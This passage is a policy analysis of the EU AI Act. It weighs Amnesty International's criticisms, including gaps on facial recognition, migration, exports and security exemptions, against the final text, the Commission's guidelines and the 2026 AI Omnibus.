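| Emotion recognition | Users must inform people | Banned in policing, borders, work and education | Banned in work and education |
| Migration profiling and forecasting | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| National security | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

A parliamentary source told Maggiore and colleagues that national security had been one of the toughest battles "and we lost it". Still, the Parliament did better than the table suggests when compared with the Commission's draft, which had no bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing or indiscriminate collection of facial images.

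Hakobyan of Amnesty International said the three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance" and that the Parliament had given in to pressure from member states. He also criticised the failure to ban exports of AI systems that would be illegal in the EU, including social scoring systems.

He was right that the Parliament had retreated on live facial recognition. "Greenlighted" is more debatable, since the deal also restricted live scanning by police and negotiators had yet to write the final text. But the details of the exceptions could not have changed Amnesty's verdict, because it had opposed any use of facial recognition for identification from the start.

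### How much was the campaign's doing?

Campaigners claimed a lot of influence. Reclaim Your Face called the Commission's 2021 draft a "direct result" of work by civil society groups like itself, and EDRi wrote after the June 2023 vote that the Parliament had "listened closely to all of our demands". The more specific claims concern deployers' duties to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments and to register high-risk systems in a public database.

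The claim about impact assessments is fairly plausible. The Commission's draft did not require deployers to do them, and the coalition had been asking for them since 2021. The Parliament put them in its position, and *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), by coalition member ECNL, celebrated the move. By December 2023 even the Council's proposal required police to complete one before using live RBI, except in an emergency. But the plenary had rejected a stronger version, so members did not simply adopt the campaign's text.

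Registration is a harder success to attribute. Governments had already accepted it for certain public bodies in December 2022, before the Parliament had a position. The draft that Henning published labels the clause a Commission compromise based on requests from both the Council and the Parliament. The coalition wanted a broader requirement that covered every deployer of a high-risk system, including private companies. It asked for this in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which Amnesty and 12 other organisations drafted for the trilogues.

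The EU's data protection authorities also called for a wider ban on biometric surveillance in June 2021, five months before the coalition's founding statement. The Parliament passed a resolution on police use of AI that October, and the rapporteur of its culture committee cited that resolution when proposing an RBI ban in European Parliament (2022). Some members therefore needed little persuading, although campaigners may have helped persuade them before 2021.

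The campaign also had much less access than industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* found that civil society groups had about one in ten of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, while companies and trade associations had two-thirds. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 12 of them with civil society. These figures don't show who was persuaded, and much of the corporate lobbying was about general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. But they make it hard to explain the bans by the amount of lobbying alone.

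Amnesty's own influence is impossible to isolate because it made most of its demands jointly with organisations that wanted the same things and met the same politicians. The closest thing to a separate test is Callamard's letter on migration, sent two weeks before the committees voted. Members did ban emotion recognition at borders, but the coalition had demanded that since 2021, and negotiators dropped the ban in December. Members never adopted the bans on profiling and forecasting. Showing that Amnesty made a difference of its own would require a draft that changed in response to its letter or a negotiator who credited it with changing their mind, and the accounts by Henning and by Maggiore and colleagues contain neither.

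## Does the final law bear out Amnesty's verdict?

The final law mostly bears out Amnesty's verdict. Nearly all the gaps that Amnesty complained about in 2024 are in the published Regulation, and the largest gaps involve migration and exports. A few of the coalition's stronger claims go further than the text supports.

In its release of 13 March 2024, Amnesty International complained that the Act did not ban the use and export of "draconian AI technologies", gave migrants less protection than other people, and lacked proper accountability and transparency. Amnesty International and its co-authors detailed these criticisms in a joint analysis on 3 April, but also acknowledged some gains. Makers of high-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements for people with disabilities. Public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use, and certain deployers must assess the effects on fundamental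 rights. People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some decisions. The co-authors also called the partial bans "an important signal" that the EU would draw red lines.

They worked from a draft dated 6 March 2024, which numbered some provisions differently. The table uses the numbering in the adopted Regulation.

| Demand | Final provision | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live RBI for everyone | Article 5(1)(h) bans it for law enforcement, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent serious threats, or find suspects in 16 types of crime | The exceptions, sales of the technology, and use at border control |
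| Ban retrospective RBI | High-risk; Article 26(10) limits police searches | Police can search for suspects in any crime |
| Ban predictive policing of people and places | Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting that someone will offend solely from their profile or personality | Predictions that also use other facts, and all forecasts about places |
| Ban emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f) bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Police, border and asylum authorities, and most commercial uses |
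| Ban four uses in migration | No specific ban; lie detectors and individual risk assessments are high-risk | All four uses remain possible, and migration forecasting is not even high-risk |
| Ban exports of prohibited systems | None | The whole demand |

The export gap follows from Article 2. The Act covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU, but it does not cover a European company that sells a system only to buyers abroad.

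Retrospective searches are harder to judge. The joint analysis describes them as "not banned at all", which is slightly too strong. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 26(10) limits them. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. To search for a known suspect, they need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours at the latest. But they don't need approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time, which is probably what police most often want from CCTV footage.

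### The exemptions for security agencies

The Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition warned that governments could use this to exempt any activity they deemed relevant to national security. The word "exclusively" makes that harder. If a police force uses the same software to look for spies and burglars, the Act covers the search for burglars. But the joint analysis also pointed to a lack of clear national procedures for checking whether a government's claim is genuine, so a false claim might stand until somebody challenged it in court.

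Police and migration authorities also escape most public scrutiny. Other public bodies register their high-risk systems in a public database, but these authorities use a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can see, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. They also disclose less. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* normally requires a public body to register information including a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. An asylum office enters only its contact details and a link to the maker's entry, and that entry leaves out what data the system uses and how it works.

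Makers who decide that a police or migration system is not high-risk must register that decision, but in the closed section and without giving their reasons. The joint analysis got this one detail wrong, at least for the final text, when it said they don't have to register the decision.

The EU's large migration databases have extra time to comply. They include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, which screens travellers who don't need a visa. Under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), AI components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control, calls this "a total exemption from the law until 2030". That's an overstatement, because the bans in Article 5 already apply to these databases. The Commission's 2021 draft was worse on this point,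 since it set no final deadline for older components.

### A lie detector in an asylum interview

Suppose an asylum office buys software that watches applicants' faces during interviews and scores how likely they are to be lying.

None of the Act's bans covers the software. The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, so the office probably couldn't use the software to monitor its interviewer's emotions, but it could use it on the applicant. The ban on predictive policing doesn't apply either, because the software assesses whether the applicant's story is true, not whether they will commit a crime.

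The software is high-risk, though, because Annex III lists polygraphs and similar tools for migration authorities. The maker might argue that it is exempt because it only performs a "preparatory task" for a human decision. But that exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and under EU data protection law, profiling includes evaluating someone's reliability. The maker would therefore have to manage risks, document the system, test it against measures chosen in advance and design it so that a person can oversee it. The asylum office would have to assign trained staff to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights.

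These duties could stop a lie detector that plainly doesn't work, because high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy. But a maker might test its product on volunteers who have been told to lie. Good results in that test would reveal little about how accurate the product is for a traumatised person speaking through an interpreter.

The applicant, their lawyer and journalists could not see the registration. The applicant should still find out about the software, because since August 2026 a separate rule has required deployers to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, with an exception for criminal investigations. Once the high-risk rules apply, the applicant could also ask for an explanation of a decision based on the score. But outsiders couldn't easily discover how many asylum offices use such software.

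The duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for new products. If the maker first sold a system before then and hasn't significantly changed its design, a public authority using it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text, explains that what counts is the date the first unit was sold. An asylum office could therefore buy an identical copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

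### Does the Act legalise live facial recognition?

Amnesty and its co-authors wrote that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses of live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. But police can't rely on the Act alone. As in the 2021 draft, the exceptions to the ban apply only in countries that have passed their own laws to allow them.

The final Act also keeps the draft's requirement for approval by a judge or an independent authority, and adds conditions. Police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system, and use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. If they start without approval in an emergency, they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

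Before the Act, no EU law specifically banned live facial recognition by police. The EU's 2016 directive on police data allowed police to process biometric data where strictly necessary and authorised by law. The Act therefore reduced what national parliaments can permit. "Paves the way" is still a reasonable political prediction, because a government that wants the technology now has a list of purposes the EU has accepted.

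As the lawyer Anton Ekker pointed out, national constitutions also still apply. So do data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, support his point. They say that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make it lawful under other laws, and give polygraphs as an example.

Rosamunde van Brakel, a surveillance researcher whom Maggiore and colleagues also quoted, was less reassured, because this kind of oversight usually comes after the harm. For live facial recognition, her objection applies mainly to emergencies and to systems that a government has exempted on national security grounds. It is much stronger for the lie detector, because no judge has to approve its use on an applicant. The applicant might only be able to challenge it after the office has rejected their claim. A court could eventually rule the software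 unlawful, but that may be too late for someone who has already been deported.

### Do any of the bans protect migrants?

The joint analysis claims that "none of the bans meaningfully apply to the migration context". Read literally, this is wrong. The bans on social scoring, on building facial recognition databases from indiscriminately collected images, and on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation all apply to migration authorities too. If someone seeks asylum because their country persecutes gay people, the asylum office can't use face analysis to test whether they are gay.

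But campaigners worried more about other uses. The Act doesn't fully ban any of the four practices that Callamard wanted to ban in migration. Its ban on live RBI protects migrants on a city street as much as anyone else, but it doesn't apply at border control, which the recitals exclude from publicly accessible spaces. The ban on predicting crime could cover a border agency that predicts offences from someone's profile alone, but it wouldn't cover predictions that a visitor will overstay a visa, unless overstaying is a crime in that country.

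Statewatch describes another tool that the Act probably does not ban, software that the EU's asylum agency is developing to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak. Nationality is not among the traits that the Act forbids authorities to infer, although a court might object if the software was really detecting ethnicity.

The coalition also said that the high-risk list leaves out fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification systems in migration. This is doubtful, because Annex III covers AI that migration authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except for checking travel documents. The coalition was right that the list omits forecasting tools, even when a government uses them to stop people from reaching the EU.

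### How the Commission reads the bans

The Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts could read the law differently.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm the main gap in the ban on predictive policing. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban as long as police don't use them to assess particular people. The ban does cover a system that predicts terrorism solely from details such as someone's age, nationality, address and type of car.

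Under the guidelines, the workplace ban on emotion recognition applies fairly broadly, protecting job applicants as well as employees. Physical states such as pain or fatigue don't count as emotions, which largely resolves the industry's worry about systems that detect drowsy pilots.

The guidelines are less helpful to protesters. The Act's definition of live identification includes short delays, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. According to the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who waited until a demonstration had dispersed could therefore search the footage under the weaker rules for retrospective use.

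The guidelines are most useful to Amnesty on social scoring. Their examples of prohibited systems include a welfare agency's fraud model that relies on irrelevant characteristics, such as having a spouse of a certain nationality. That resembles the Dutch childcare benefits model, which scored non-citizens as riskier. Amnesty used the Dutch case to argue for a ban on predictive policing, but the social scoring ban may fit it best.

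These readings are still largely untested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans in their first year.

### The AI Omnibus

The Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

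Its main effect is to delay the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including those in policing and migration, were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the start date moves from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission argued that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice. According to the final text, the two main problems were that the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have raised costs and might have led countries to apply the rules differently.

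This is a good argument for giving software makers more time, since it's hard to show that a product is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. It is a weaker argument for delaying deployers' duties. An asylum office can consider how a lie detector might affect applicants' rights without a technical standard, but the Omnibus postponed that assessment as well.

The Omnibus also reduced what makers have to publish when they decide that a system on the high-risk list is not really high-risk. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system, though they still have to name the exemption they rely on. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi welcomed the failure of an attempt to abolish this registration requirement altogether, but warned that the missing details would make it harder for campaigners to track a system from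 one country to another.

The Omnibus also brought gains by adding bans, due to apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The bans can apply even if a product's maker never intended this use, provided the misuse is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. In 2021, the coalition had wanted lawmakers to ban the sale of facial recognition on similar grounds.

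The Omnibus did not change the provisions behind the migration and export gaps. The Act still does not ban lie detectors in asylum interviews, the large databases still have until the end of 2030 to comply, and European companies can still export systems that they cannot sell in the EU.

Amnesty opposed the Omnibus even though it had called the original Act a failure. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amnesty's complaint in 2024 was that the Act protected too few people, and the joint analysis ended with a promise to get "as many wins out of this Regulation as possible". EDRi likewise objected that lawmakers had reopened key parts of the Act before those parts began to apply. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, which was especially harmful for people on the move. Lawmakers had refused to ban lie detectors and risk profiling at borders, so those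 duties were the main protection the Act offered against these practices.
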